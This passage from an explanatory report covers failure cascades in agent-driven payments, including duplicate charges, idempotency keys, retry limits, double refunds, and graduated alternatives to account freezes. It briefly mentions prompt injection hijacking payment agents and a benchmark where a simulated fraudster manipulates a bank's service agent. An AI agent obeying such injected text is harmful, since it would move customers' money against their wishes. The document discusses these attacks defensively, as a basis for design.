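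Lost messages can be equally hard to notice. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, none of which involved payments. Among failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, and the share rose to 76% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. Testers should therefore also try incomplete messages, such as a dispute that reaches the bank without the customer's evidence. They should confirm that each error reached its target, because an agent that stops early may never receive the message, and the run would then look like a success.

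### What to count

A chain test should record how many automated actions follow the error, how long the customer takes to recover and how much money the customer loses. In the earlier example, the false alert on 2 March led to seven actions: a freeze, two returned debits, two returned-payment fees and two late fees. If the bank lifted the freeze on 16 March and the owner paid both bills that day, recovery would take 14 days and the loss would be $145.

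Recovery should mean that the customer can use the account again and has paid the delayed bills. Measuring only until the bank lifts the freeze would make recovery look faster than it was for the customer. The results should list the $1,400 in the frozen account separately from losses, because the owner gets it back but couldn't use it to buy food for two weeks.

A test that delays messages between payment agents should report both the average and the median extra running time. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) divides the extra running time of a group of agents by the length of the delay introduced. In ChatDev, a simulated software company of agents, a one-second delay to a single message added 59 seconds on average, but the median was under seven. A few very slow runs must account for most of the average, and some of the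 extra time may be ordinary variation between runs. The effects of delays in payment chains are likely to be just as uneven.

Finding rare runaway chains takes many test runs. If one false alert in 100 leads to a runaway chain, a tester needs about 300 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The company should then repeat the test with the safeguards switched off one at a time, to learn which ones help. It should also repeat the test during a simulated surge of disputes like the one that led Bank of America to adopt its filter.

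A chain test costs more than testing agents separately, so a company may want to narrow down the designs first. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) reports that measurements of how individual agents respond to errors can predict which groups spread errors most. The matrix estimate uses the same idea, and a chain test would show whether the estimate's predictions hold for payments.

### How close published studies have come

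No published study appears to have tested a whole chain of fraud, dispute and payment systems in this way. The closest starting point is probably *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), an open-source simulator of Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. Depending on a transfer's fraud score, the simulator can let it through, block it or hold it for a human analyst. A held transfer goes through if no analyst decides within 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. Victims of fraud can ask for their money back, and the simulator calculates how much remains in the thieves' accounts.

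PixSim can already show how a staff shortage changes a rule's effect. Under one fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired before an analyst reached them. Scheduling the same total hours to match the busiest times reduced this to 2%. The simulator also matches the share of disputed money that Brazilian banks recovered in 2025, but not the figures for February to April 2026.

But PixSim includes no language-model agents, and it assumes the harm that a chain test would measure. For each legitimate transfer that the bank blocks, it counts a harm of R$50 plus 2% of the amount. The real harm depends on what the customer was trying to pay for and what the recipient's software does when the money doesn't arrive. Adding direct debits, billing software and a customer's agent would let a researcher measure this harm.

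Other studies cover different parts of the chain. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) gives a bank's customer-service agent tools to freeze cards, file disputes and move money, and has a simulated fraudster try to manipulate it. The four agents tested handled between 49% and 65% of 107 attacks safely. The benchmark tests one agent's judgement under deliberate attack and does not include separate systems that trigger one another. *Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress* (2026) simulates customers and merchants during a payment outage, using numbers that do not come from any particular institution. *FINESSE* (2026) simulates merchants, customers and bank policies, and could supply realistic background purchases.

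*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) illustrates its proposed design with an invented scenario that closely resembles a chain test. A corrupted sanctions list reverses the status of 47 records, and a monitoring program notices the unusual approvals 11 seconds later, before the error can spread to the remaining payments. Because the scenario is invented, it provides no evidence that the design works.

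Rupawalla plans to add interacting institutions to Bank-World. A bank does not have to wait for them, because it owns the fraud detector, the restriction rules, the direct debit system and the dispute filter. It could connect test copies of these four and use landlords' and lenders' published fees in place of their software. This test would omit anything the other companies' agents might do, but it would have covered every step that Bank of America automated in 2020.

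## Preventing duplicate payments, repeated attempts and double refunds

Several of the agents in the 2026 tests paid twice for the same thing. Companies can prevent many such duplicates with fixed code that does not depend on the agent's judgement. The code first checks whether the customer allowed the payment, then whether it has already been sent, and finally how often the agent may try again. If a duplicate gets through, the shop and the bank need a way to avoid refunding it twice.

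### A signed record of what the customer allowed

A shop that receives an order from an agent cannot tell from the order alone what the customer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of the customer's permission. If anyone alters a mandate, its signature no longer matches. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

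The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the card network, the shop's payment processor and the company that holds the customer's card details, such as a digital wallet. If the customer is present, they approve the finished cart. Otherwise, they approve a set of limits beforehand, called an open mandate, which the agent later completes with a closed mandate for one particular cart.

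Suppose the account owner from the earlier examples wants one coat and will be away when the agent finds it. The purchase would go as follows.

1. The agent drafts the limits: one coat, from one named shop, for at most $200, within the next hour.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows these limits to the owner, who approves them with a fingerprint or a similar check. Software behind the screen signs the open mandates and ties them to the agent's own key, so no other program can use them.
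3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs it.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart. They include a hash of the cart, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anything in the cart changes.
5. The wallet checks the payee and the amount and releases a payment token. The shop checks the items, and its processor checks that the token belongs to this cart.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts that record success or an error.

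Every check must run in fixed code, even at a company that uses a language model to talk to the agent. AP2 treats every agent as a possible attacker because its design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads hijacks its behaviour.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the limits a customer can set. Some can be checked from the request alone, while others require a history of earlier payments.

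| What the customer limits | How | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | A list of allowed shops | This request |
| Amount of one payment | A maximum and an optional minimum | This request |
| Period | Earliest and latest payment dates, and an expiry time for the mandate | This request and a clock |
| Frequency | An interval, from daily to annual, and a maximum number of payments | Dates and number of earlier payments |
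| Total spending | A budget | The sum of earlier payments |

The customer can also keep final approval of each purchase by signing only finished carts. If a shop or wallet cannot determine whether a purchase fits an open mandate, it can return an error that brings the customer back to approve the purchase.

Budgets are harder to enforce than limits on single payments. If two companies kept separate tallies of a $200 budget, each could approve $200. In 2026, EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, released a draft framework for a shared record of what a customer has authorised. It is meant for cases such as cumulative budgets and recurring purchases, where several companies need the same up-to-date information.

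Confusing cents with dollars can also make a limit wrong. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If an owner's $200 limit were entered as 20,000 cents and the wallet read that number as dollars, the limit would become $20,000. A developer can catch this error by checking that the wallet rejects a $201 payment before the agent goes live.

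American Express published a similar scheme, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes four stages. First, the customer confirms their identity and approves the shop, budget and any other conditions the agent has recorded. Second, the system creates an identifier for these instructions and a token that represents the main limits. Third, the token can be exchanged for a payment credential that works within those limits and replaces the card number at checkout. Fourth, companies can use the identifier and token to compare the purchase with the approval, including during a dispute.

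The scheme differs from existing ones mainly in that the card issuer receives the customer's instructions before the agent buys anything, according to The Paypers. A fraud detector could use those instructions as evidence that an unusual purchase was expected, which might prevent some false positives. The scheme had no live integrations in October, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), so there was no real-world evidence of this. Mastercard also maintains a draft open specification for signed permissions, according to its *Verifiable Intent (VI)*.

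### One permission, two coats

An agent with permission to buy one coat could still buy two by filling two carts and presenting the same open mandate with each, because each purchase would be within the mandate's limits. AP2 therefore forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the first attempt.

This rule is weak because it binds mainly the agent. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* allows wallets, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates but does not require them to. The documentation suggests putting fixed code between the language model and the agent's signing key to check each mandate before signing it. Anyone building a payment agent should treat this as essential. The code should also read the receipts directly, because a language model might misread an error or invent a rejection.

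The cart's hash cannot replace this check, because if the agent starts again, the shop signs a new cart with a new hash. The hashes differ even if both carts contain the same coat at the same price, because AP2 requires a signature method with a random component. A processor that looked only for repeated hashes would treat the two carts as separate purchases.

The rule works well when the first attempt clearly succeeds or fails. But if no receipt arrives, an agent following the rule can neither finish the purchase nor try again. AP2 relies on the surrounding shopping protocol to define the messages for resolving this.

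### A payment with no reply

Suppose the agent orders the coat at 10:00:00 and has received no reply by 10:00:30. The delay has three possible explanations, and the agent cannot tell which is true.

| What happened | If the agent sends a new order | If the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The order never reached the shop | One coat | No coat |
| The shop is still processing the order | Two coats | One coat, which the owner does not expect |
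| The shop took the payment, but its reply got lost | Two coats | One coat, which the owner does not expect |

An idempotency key makes it safe to send the order again. Before the first attempt, the agent's software creates the key, a unique label for the order, and stores it. The software attaches the same key every time it sends the order. The shop looks up the key before taking any money. If the key is new, the shop processes the order. If the shop has seen the key before, it returns the result of the first attempt instead of selling the owner a second coat.

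The agent's software can also send the shop a status query to find out what happened to the order with that key. Its next step should depend on the answer.

| The shop's answer | What the agent's software should do |
|---|---|
| Completed | Record the purchase and stop |
| In progress | Wait and ask again |
| Failed | Stop, and treat any further attempt as a new decision |
| Not found | Send the order again with the same key |

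The last answer is the most dangerous. The order may still be on its way, as in Li's experiments with slow requests, but an agent could easily conclude that it never arrived and send it again. Reusing the key removes the danger because the shop will recognise the second copy to arrive as a duplicate.

The shop must also record the key before it takes the money, and in a way that lets only one request claim it, since two copies can arrive within the same millisecond. It should store the order's details with the key and refuse a request that has the same key but a different amount. It also has to store keys for longer than anyone might keep retrying. Stripe, for example, has long reserved the right to delete keys after 24 hours. If an agent's software failed on Friday evening and resumed on Monday with the same key, the second request could go through as a new payment.

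A key also protects only one step of a payment. When the shop passes the payment to its processor, it needs another key for that request. Otherwise, if the request times out and the shop retries it, the processor could charge the customer twice for an order the agent sent once.

### How an agent gets around the key

A conventional program retries a failed request by resending the same stored data. A language-model agent told to buy a coat may instead return to its task, see no completed purchase and write a new order. The new order gets a new idempotency key, so the shop treats it as a second purchase. Telling the model to reuse keys may help, but the agent can lose that instruction when it starts a new session or summarises a long conversation.

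In Srivastava and Paul's simulated traffic, about 20% of payments fail and agents retry 70% of the failures. Only 35% of the retries reuse the idempotency key, and the rest pay twice. Out of 10,000 payments, about 2,000 fail, agents retry about 1,400 of those, and about 910 of the retries result in a duplicate payment.

| Stage | Payments |
|---|---|
| Sent | 10,000 |
| Failed (20.3%) | 2,030 |
| Retried (70% of those) | 1,421 |
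| Retried with the same key | 497 |
| Retried without it and paid twice | 924 |

The failure rate comes from real payments, but the figure of 924 depends on the simulation's settings and does not estimate how often agents pay twice in practice. The simulation also assumes that every retry without the old key causes a loss. Many real failures, such as a refused card, move no money, so retrying after one would not create a duplicate payment.

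The best remedy is to have fixed code choose the key instead of the model. When the owner approves the purchase of one coat, the code can create a key, a label for that purchase, and attach it to every attempt, whatever wording or session the agent uses. Shop, price and time may not reveal a duplicate, because they can be the same whether the owner bought two coats for twins or was charged twice for one. Srivastava and Paul use two labels, one for a retry and one for the underlying request, and found that only the second could distinguish a duplicate charge from a genuine repeat purchase.

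Duplicate checks should compare all of an agent's payments, not just those from one session. In the real payments that Srivastava and Paul examined, every settlement identified the agent, but fewer than 1% had a session label.

Even a purchase label does not prevent a duplicate order if the agent switches to another shop. Suppose the first shop does not reply and the agent orders the coat elsewhere. The second shop has no record of the label, so it has no reason to refuse the order. Only the software that signs for the agent, or a wallet that both payments pass through, can detect that one approved purchase has produced two orders. The signing software should refuse to sign the second order until the first shop has confirmed a cancellation.

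The agent's receipts should also be checked when a seller asks for money again. An idempotency key does not help in this case, because the agent answers the seller's new demand with a new payment. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before every payment.

### How long to wait before trying again

Retrying a payment that has definitely failed cannot duplicate it, but repeated attempts can still do harm. They can look like a thief testing stolen cards, and some banks charge a fee for each returned debit. Software should therefore wait longer after each failure before retrying. If it waits one minute, then two, four and eight, it makes four retries in 15 minutes, instead of the 15 it would make by retrying every minute.

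How long software should wait before retrying a payment depends on why the payment failed. A network fault may clear in seconds, so delays of seconds or minutes make sense. An account without enough money will probably stay short until the next payday, so a retry after eight minutes will almost certainly fail. If the bank has frozen the account, no delay is reliably long enough, and the software should stop retrying and tell the owner.

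Random delays keep many programs from retrying at once. Suppose a bank's system fails briefly at noon, causing 6,000 payments to fail. If every program tries again after exactly 60 seconds, the bank receives 6,000 requests at 12:01 and may fail again. If each program instead picks a random moment within those 60 seconds, the bank receives about 100 requests a second. Staggered timing also helped in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

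Retries also multiply when several programs make them. If the agent, the shop's software and the payment processor each make three attempts, the bank can receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 payment requests for one coat. It is safer to let only one program retry and have the others report the failure back.

### Limits in payment rules

Payment networks limit repeated attempts, but the limits vary widely. The card figures in this table are from 2025. Both networks revise them often, so a merchant should confirm the current numbers with its processor.

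| Source of the limit | What it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nacha | US direct debits returned for lack of money | Two more attempts, within 180 days of the first |
| Visa | Refused card payments | 15 more attempts in 30 days, and none if the bank says it will never approve the payment |
| Mastercard | Refused card payments | Extra fees after 10 refusals in 24 hours or 35 in 30 days |
| CFPB payday lending rule | Withdrawals by certain lenders | None after two failures in a row, unless the customer gives new permission |

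Nacha's rules allow a company to retry a returned debit twice only when the account lacked money. After most other returns, the company has to correct the cause before it can resubmit the debit. If a bank returns the rent debit because the account is frozen, the landlord's billing software should therefore not treat the return as an ordinary shortage and try twice more. A company also may not avoid the limit by changing the amount or the description and submitting the same debt as a new debit.

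The card limits are too generous to prevent a cascade. An agent could try one card 15 times in an afternoon without exceeding Visa's limit, but a fraud detector might restrict the account after the fourth attempt. The limits are meant to stop merchants from burdening the network with hopeless requests, and they apply to each card separately. An agent with three cards and a bank account could make dozens of attempts to pay one bill without exceeding any limit.

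The CFPB's rule for lenders suits this problem better because it counts failed withdrawals across payment methods. If a direct debit and a debit card charge both fail for lack of money, the lender cannot try a third method without new permission. A successful withdrawal resets the count. The rule covers loans due within 45 days, certain loans with a large final payment, and loans that cost more than 36% a year and let the lender withdraw payments from the borrower's account.

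The CFPB adopted the rule in 2017, but lawsuits delayed it, and lenders did not have to comply until 30 March 2025. Two days earlier, the agency announced that it would not prioritise penalties for violations and was considering a narrower rule. The announcement did not repeal the limit, and state attorneys general can enforce CFPB rules. A lender that ignored the limit would be relying on a federal policy that could change. Lenders should also check for later amendments.

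A company that builds an agent can borrow the rule's approach by counting attempts per bill instead of per card. For example, it might allow one retry after a temporary refusal, none after a permanent one, and no change of payment method without the owner's approval. These limits would occasionally delay a payment that a third attempt would have completed on time. But they would weaken the link from failed payments to new restrictions, which had the largest effect in the matrix example.

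### Two refunds for one coat

Refunds can be duplicated too. A customer who was charged for an unwanted second coat can ask the shop for a refund and also dispute the payment with the bank. The shop and the bank may each return the money without knowing that the other has done so, especially if the customer has a shopping agent that requests returns and a separate app that files disputes.

The account from the earlier example shows what can follow. The dates and amounts are again illustrative.

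| Date | Event | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | The dispute app disputes the $200 charge, and the shopping agent asks the shop for a refund | $100 |
| 12 March | The shop refunds $200 | $300 |
| 22 March | The bank, still investigating, gives a $200 provisional credit | $500 |
| 1 April | The agent spends $400 | $100 |
| 19 April | The bank learns of the refund and takes back its credit | −$100 |

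If the bank has also filed a chargeback, the shop is out $400 for a $200 coat until it proves it already gave a refund. The owner has done nothing dishonest and may not have known that both programs had requested the money back. But the double claim resembles a common kind of fraud, so a dispute filter might freeze the account.

The bank could have caught this duplicate by itself, because the refund went to the account it was investigating. The bank would have more trouble matching a refund that the shop paid as store credit, sent to another card or reduced by a return fee. It also cannot see a refund that the shop has promised but not yet sent.

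A shared case record would cover all of these situations. The shop, the bank and the customer's software would attach every claim to the original payment, and each company would check how much remained before paying. If the customer paid *P*, the shop has refunded or promised *R*, and the bank has credited *C*, then the most that anyone may still pay is

*P* − *R* − *C*.

When the shop promises $200 on 9 March, the remainder falls from $200 to zero, and the bank can see that a second payment would be a duplicate. The record has to change as soon as the shop makes the promise. If it changed only when the money arrived, both companies could check it on the same morning, see $200 remaining and both pay. A promise also needs an expiry date, so that a shop cannot block the bank's refund indefinitely by promising money it never sends.

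The record should not delay a dispute. A customer who waits for the shop before telling the bank could miss the 60-day deadline for reporting an error, and a shop's promise of a refund does not end the bank's duty to investigate. The dispute app should file on time and mention the pending refund. The bank can then ask the shop whether it has sent the money before the bank gives a provisional credit.

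Existing systems provide only parts of such a record. Visa and Mastercard each own a service that can warn a merchant of a dispute before it becomes a chargeback, so the merchant can report a refund it has already made. AP2's receipts can show what the customer approved and whether the payment succeeded, but they have no field for a later refund. EMVCo's draft may be the closest to what is needed because it would let companies retrieve and update a record after the purchase, though its main purpose is to record what the customer authorised.

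American Express's planned protection against agents' errors will require customers to start a return with the shop first, where possible, ABC Money reports. This should reduce double refunds, but the return may still be unfinished when the customer claims, so American Express would still need to know whether the shop had issued a refund.

### A single wrong payment

All of these controls can work as intended while the agent still buys the wrong coat. If the coat costs $190 and comes from the approved shop, a mandate for any coat up to $200 permits it. The other controls do not block the order either, because it has its own key, no one retries it, and no other refund is pending. AP2 lets the customer list acceptable products by their codes, which can help. But no one can check a purchase against an instruction such as "a really nice coat", and American Express warns that its protection may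 not cover instructions of this kind.

Dishonest sellers can also stay within the limits. Srivastava and Paul point out that a signed cart would make some overcharging easier to detect, because the wallet could compare the final charge with the price the shop agreed to. But a shop could still pass that check by inflating the price in the cart from the start, or by charging the full price and delivering a cheaper product. None of the evidence in their benchmark can reveal the second kind of fraud.

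A spending limit can cap the loss. On 1 March the owner has $1,800 and must pay $1,300 in rent and car payments that week. A total limit of $500 leaves enough for both bills even if everything the agent buys is a mistake. The limit does not prevent a freeze, because the bank's fraud detector may still flag a permitted purchase.

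## Holding suspect money without freezing the whole account

When a fraud detector flags a purchase that the customer allowed, the cost to the customer depends largely on which restriction the bank chooses. In the example of the two coats, a freeze led to $145 in fees. If the bank had delayed only the second $200 order, the other $1,400 would have covered the rent and the car payment, and the owner would have paid no fees.

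### A ladder of six responses

A bank's possible responses form a ladder, from a question that costs the customer almost nothing to a freeze that stops everything.

| Response | Fraud it stops | Bills it breaks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer | A stranger's payment with a stolen card number | None, if the customer answers in time | The customer confirms the payment |
| Delay one payment | One theft or one payment to a scammer | Only the delayed one | The customer confirms it, or a time limit expires |
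| Hold one item, usually a deposit | Withdrawals against a bad cheque | Any that depended on that deposit | The cheque clears, or a time limit expires |
| Block new debits | Payments to anyone the account has not paid before | The first payment to a new landlord or lender | The customer approves the recipient |
| Block the card | All further use of a stolen card | Groceries, subscriptions and bills charged to the card | The bank issues a new card |
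| Freeze the account | Every withdrawal | All of them | The customer proves their identity, or the bank finishes investigating |

The order suits most customers, but someone who pays rent by card would be hurt more by a blocked card than by a block on new debits.

Asking the customer works only if the right person answers. A thief who has changed the phone number on the account will receive the bank's text message and confirm the payment. A shopping agent that reads its owner's messages might confirm its own mistaken purchase. Asking in the bank's app and requiring a fingerprint is safer.

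If the bank delays a payment, both the bank and the shop should report the payment as in progress so that a shopping agent does not order again elsewhere.

To block only debits to new payees, a bank needs software that can tell them from established ones. Without it, the bank has to block every debit, and the customer loses the use of the money just as in a freeze.

A freeze may not stop incoming money, but the customer often can't use what arrives. CBS News' *What happens if your bank account is frozen by mistake?* says a mistaken freeze can clear in a day or two, but a review can take weeks. A second account at the same company may not help. In The Irish Times' *Revolut leaves customers without cash and tells them to sling their hook* (2026), a couple describe trying to pay for €30 of groceries with cards for their joint account and both personal accounts. A security check had disabled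 all three. They say Revolut gave no warning of the check and later closed the accounts without explaining why.

### Time limits on a held deposit

US law already regulates holds on suspect cheques. Regulation CC normally makes banks release deposited money on a fixed timetable, but a bank may wait longer if it has reasonable cause to believe a cheque will not be paid. According to eCFR's *§ 229.13 Exceptions*, the bank needs facts that would convince a reasonable person, and it can't rely on the type of cheque or customer. It must tell the customer in writing how much it is holding, why, and when the money will be available. The usual maximum extension is one, five or six business days, depending on the cheque, and the bank has to justify anything longer.

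The regulation also limits fees after a mistaken hold. If the bank gave no written notice when the customer made the deposit, and the cheque turns out to be good, the bank must either charge no overdraft fees for the hold or tell the customer how to claim a refund of them.

These exceptions do not cover cash or electronic payments, according to America's Credit Unions' *An Overview of the Reasonable Cause to Doubt Collectibility Exception*. A bill before Congress, H.R. 9331, would let banks hold incoming wire transfers too. *Proposed House Bill Aims to Expand Holds for Suspected Fraudulent Checks* (Gorshein, Nionakis and colleagues, 2026) explains that banks often have to release money before their fraud staff can check it, and then absorb the loss. The bill passed a House committee on 30 June 2026 and still needed votes in both chambers in late July.

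The bill leaves regulators to set the maximum length of a hold based on reasonable suspicion. As Gorshein and colleagues describe it, the bill bans overdraft fees caused by a wire hold only if the bank failed to give written notice. A bank that sent the notice could still charge a customer for a shortfall that its own mistake created.

India's central bank has proposed firmer limits in draft rules of September 2026, which cover accounts that may be passing on the proceeds of online fraud. Kumar (2026) describes the timetable in *Explained*. For a hold placed on 2 March, it would work as follows.

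| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The customer's 20 days to explain the payment end |
| 10 days after the explanation | The bank decides, and lifts the hold at once if satisfied |
| 1 April | The bank decides even if the customer has not replied |
| 1 May | The hold ordinarily ends after 60 days, unless the police or another authority instructs otherwise |

The bank would usually hold only the suspect amount and restrict the whole account as a last resort. *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports a similar ruling from August that a bank can't hold more than the disputed amount once investigators have identified it.

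The draft's most useful feature is that a hold expires if nobody acts, so a forgotten case does not leave a customer without money indefinitely. But a customer whose salary is held for 60 days could miss two rent payments. The rules would not take effect until April 2027, so nobody yet knows how well banks will follow them.

### How Wells Fargo responded to suspect deposits

From at least 2011 to October 2016, when Wells Fargo believed that a customer had made a fraudulent deposit, it typically went straight to the most severe response and froze all the customer's accounts, according to the CFPB's 2022 consent order. Customers could not reach any of their money for an average of at least two weeks. The practice affected more than one million people. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the findings.

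The freeze usually ended when the bank closed the accounts and returned the money. The customer then needed a new account, and presumably had to give the new number to an employer and to every company that billed the old one.

The CFPB's order says the bank relied largely on an automated system that flagged accounts for employees to review. In its press release, the agency blamed a "faulty automated filter", which could suggest that no person was involved. The order shows that having employees in the process did not prevent the harm, but it is poor evidence about the quality of their judgement because it does not say how carefully they checked or how many accounts they cleared.

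Better review would have helped only some of these customers. Suppose an employee correctly decides that a $900 cheque looks forged, and the account also contains $1,400 in wages. Under its usual practice, the bank would still freeze the wages. An item-level hold on the $900 would stop anyone from withdrawing money against the cheque and leave the $1,400 available for bills.

Wells Fargo later began to use such holds where it judged them sufficient. It also agreed to provide more than $160 million to the affected customers, or roughly $160 each, and the order set a minimum of $150. That would just cover the $145 in fees from the two-coat example. It would not go far for someone who lost a car or a home, though the order does not say how many customers suffered losses of that size because of a freeze. (The $1.7 billion penalty in the same order also covered car loans, mortgages and overdraft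 fees.)

The order required Wells Fargo to use an item-level hold, or another restraint short of a full freeze, when this was reasonable and would prevent further fraud. But the bank could still use two broader restrictions, "Block all Debits" and "Block all Debits and Credits", when they were reasonable and appropriate to protect the bank, its customers or payment systems from fraud. A customer can't spend any money from an account with all debits blocked, so this exception permits much the same harm as a freeze.

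That requirement no longer applies even to Wells Fargo, which announced on 28 January 2025 that the order had terminated (Wells Fargo, 2025). The CFPB based its findings about the freezes on the general ban on unfair practices, which still applies to every US bank.

### Proving identity to U.S. Bank

A bank that freezes an account needs a quick way for an innocent owner to regain access. U.S. Bank lacked one during the pandemic, when it held unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for at least 19 states and the District of Columbia. In the summer of 2020 it adopted new criteria for freezing these accounts and froze tens of thousands that belonged to people who were entitled to benefits.

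In its 2023 order, the CFPB found that the bank acted unfairly because cardholders had no adequate way to prove their identity and regain access to their frozen accounts in time. The CFPB did not fault the bank for the freezes themselves.

| Period | How cardholders could prove their identity | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| August to 27 September 2020 | Send documents by fax or through the website | Staff were slow to review documents and rejected some as blurry |
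| 28 September to 21 October 2020 | Photograph themselves and an identity card with a phone | Staff had instructions to offer this only for certain kinds of freeze |
| Late October to mid-November 2020 | The same phone check, now for other freezes too | Staff often still told callers to send a fax |
| December 2020 | The same phone check | Half of the submissions failed |

Callers who used the fax were told at first to send a government identity card, a Social Security card and a 2019 tax document. Many had to send everything more than once because staff gave them incomplete or wrong advice about how to correct what they had sent. The phone check did not give immediate feedback until March 2021.

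For freezes that began between August and November 2020, eligible cardholders took a month or longer on average to regain access to their accounts. A month-long freeze includes the due date of every monthly bill at least once. Until January 2021, the bank's fraud controls also kept freezing the accounts of people who had already proved their identity.

U.S. Bank defended itself by pointing to a 40-fold increase in state unemployment benefits, according to Banking Dive. An increase that large would strain any procedure, which helps explain the backlog. It is a weaker excuse for the weeks when the bank had a phone check but its staff did not offer it to everyone.

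The CFPB ordered the bank to set aside $5.7 million for customers and pay a $15 million penalty. The OCC (2023) fined it another $15 million. The CFPB's order also barred the bank from demanding identity documents unless it could process them promptly, and required it to keep testing its identity checks. These tests could usefully measure the share of innocent customers who pass on the first attempt and the time from freeze to release, separately for each rule that can freeze an account.

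These duties were supposed to last at least five years, until December 2028. The CFPB ended them on 22 September 2025, the same day it ended Apple's, and waived any alleged non-compliance. According to the CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025), the bank had by then paid the penalty and compensated customers, but the agency wrote only that the bank was "taking steps" to prevent future violations. The early end is therefore little evidence that the identity checks now work.

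### When a full freeze is justified

The Community Bankers Association of Illinois (2025) asked federal regulators for broad exemptions that would let banks extend holds, freeze accounts or close them when they suspect fraud. The best argument for these powers is that a bank may have to act before it can investigate. Stolen money can pass quickly through several accounts, as the Indian law firm AMLEGALS points out.

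Freezing the whole account makes most sense when a thief has taken it over. Blocking the card doesn't stop someone who can log in and send an instant transfer, and delaying one payment leaves the rest of the balance exposed. With a suspect deposit, the bank already knows which money is in doubt and can hold only that money.

A rough calculation shows how much the evidence matters. Suppose the bank can either delay the second $200 order or freeze the account, which holds another $1,400. The freeze saves $1,400 if a thief would otherwise have emptied the account, and costs the owner $145 in fees if not. If *x* is the chance that a thief would empty it, the freeze reduces the expected loss when

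1,400*x* > 145(1 − *x*),

or when *x* is above about 9%. An alert in the earlier example was right 15% of the time. A freeze would then be worthwhile only if, in about 63% of real frauds, the thief would have emptied the account despite the delay. If someone had also just changed the password and phone number from an unfamiliar device, the chance of fraud might be 80%, and 12% would be enough. These figures are illustrative. They also leave out the harm of two weeks without money for food, so the evidence for a freeze should be stronger than the formula suggests.

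Even during a takeover, the bank could let established bills through. A thief gains nothing when the rent reaches a landlord whom the owner has paid for three years. In the example, a freeze with exceptions for the rent and the car loan would have avoided all $145 in fees, although the owner would still have needed another way to buy food. The bank should check how old each debit is, because a thief could have added one recently.

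A court order or sanctions can require a bank to block money, and the bank then can't make exceptions on its own. US banks must also report suspected crimes to the government, and they can't tell the customer about the report. This gives staff a reason to say as little as possible.

But the secrecy applies to the report, and a bank can usually tell a customer that it has restricted an account and what to do next. Under India's draft rules, banks would have to give the customer the reason for a hold and an officer's contact details, and would keep filing confidential reports, according to Zee News' *Money mules*. A notice that identifies the suspect payment and the documents needed would let an honest customer respond without showing a thief how the detector works.

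A freeze should have an end date, after which someone has to justify continuing it, because the original reason may weaken within days. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, is suing Bank of America. Horn says the bank suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it, and that 18 months later he still could not get the money. Even if the bank had good grounds to restrict the account, 18 months is far longer than it needs to stop a fast withdrawal.

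### Undoing a mistaken freeze

Suppose the bank discovers on 16 March that it froze the account from the two-coat example by mistake. The owner has $1,400 and owes the landlord $1,085 and the lender $360, including fees. If the owner pays the landlord first, only $315 remains, so the payment to the lender can fail and cause another fee.

The bank can avoid this by compensating the owner before anyone tries the missed payments again.

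| Step on 16 March | Balance | Bills and fees owed |
|---|---|---|
| The bank clears the flag and restores access | $1,400 | $1,445 |
| The bank credits $145 for the other companies' fees | $1,545 | $1,445 |
| The owner pays the landlord | $460 | $360 |
| The owner pays the lender | $100 | $0 |

The owner ends with $100, the same as without the freeze. The refund for the second coat is separate and can come later.

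Before restoring access, the bank should clear the flag and record that the owner has proved their identity. Otherwise the same rule may freeze the account again, as happened at U.S. Bank. The bank must then release every account and card it restricted because of the flag.

Resending every missed payment can cause some bills to be paid twice. The landlord's software starts each direct debit, so the bank can't repeat one by itself. If the owner pays the rent by transfer and the landlord's software then retries the failed debit, the landlord collects twice. The bank should give the owner a list of every failed payment so the owner can decide which to make and which to cancel. The owner should also ask the landlord and the lender to cancel any pending attempts before sending money, and tell the shopping agent not to pay the same bills.

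The bank can refund its own fees without waiting for a complaint. For other companies' fees, a fixed payment like Wells Fargo's $150 is quick and requires no receipts, but it may be far too small for some people. The CFPB's order against U.S. Bank provided a lump sum for the time customers went without access to their accounts, plus further compensation for those who could show larger losses. A bank that freezes an account by mistake could offer the same without being ordered to.

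Records of the freeze can still harm the owner after the money is back. If the bank leaves the alert labelled as fraud, a detector trained on that label may flag similar purchases. If the bank reported the owner to a screening agency such as ChexSystems, it needs to withdraw the report. The lender may also have reported the missed car payment to a credit bureau. US lenders generally report a payment only when it is at least 30 days late, so the payment in the example probably wasn't reported, but U.S. Bank's customers often waited long enough for a missed payment to be reported. The bank can't correct the lender's report, but it can give the owner a letter confirming that it froze the account by mistake.

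Finally, the bank should send a correction, with the original alert's reference number, to every system that acted on the false flag. It can find them using the trigger map, which lists the systems that read the fraud detector's output. Each system should confirm that it has reversed what it did, because a dispute filter that still counts the freeze as a sign of fraud could reject the owner's next claim. The bank should check the account again on 3 and 5 April, when the next rent and car payments are due. If either payment fails even though the account has enough money, some system is probably still using the old flag.

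## Setting circuit breakers

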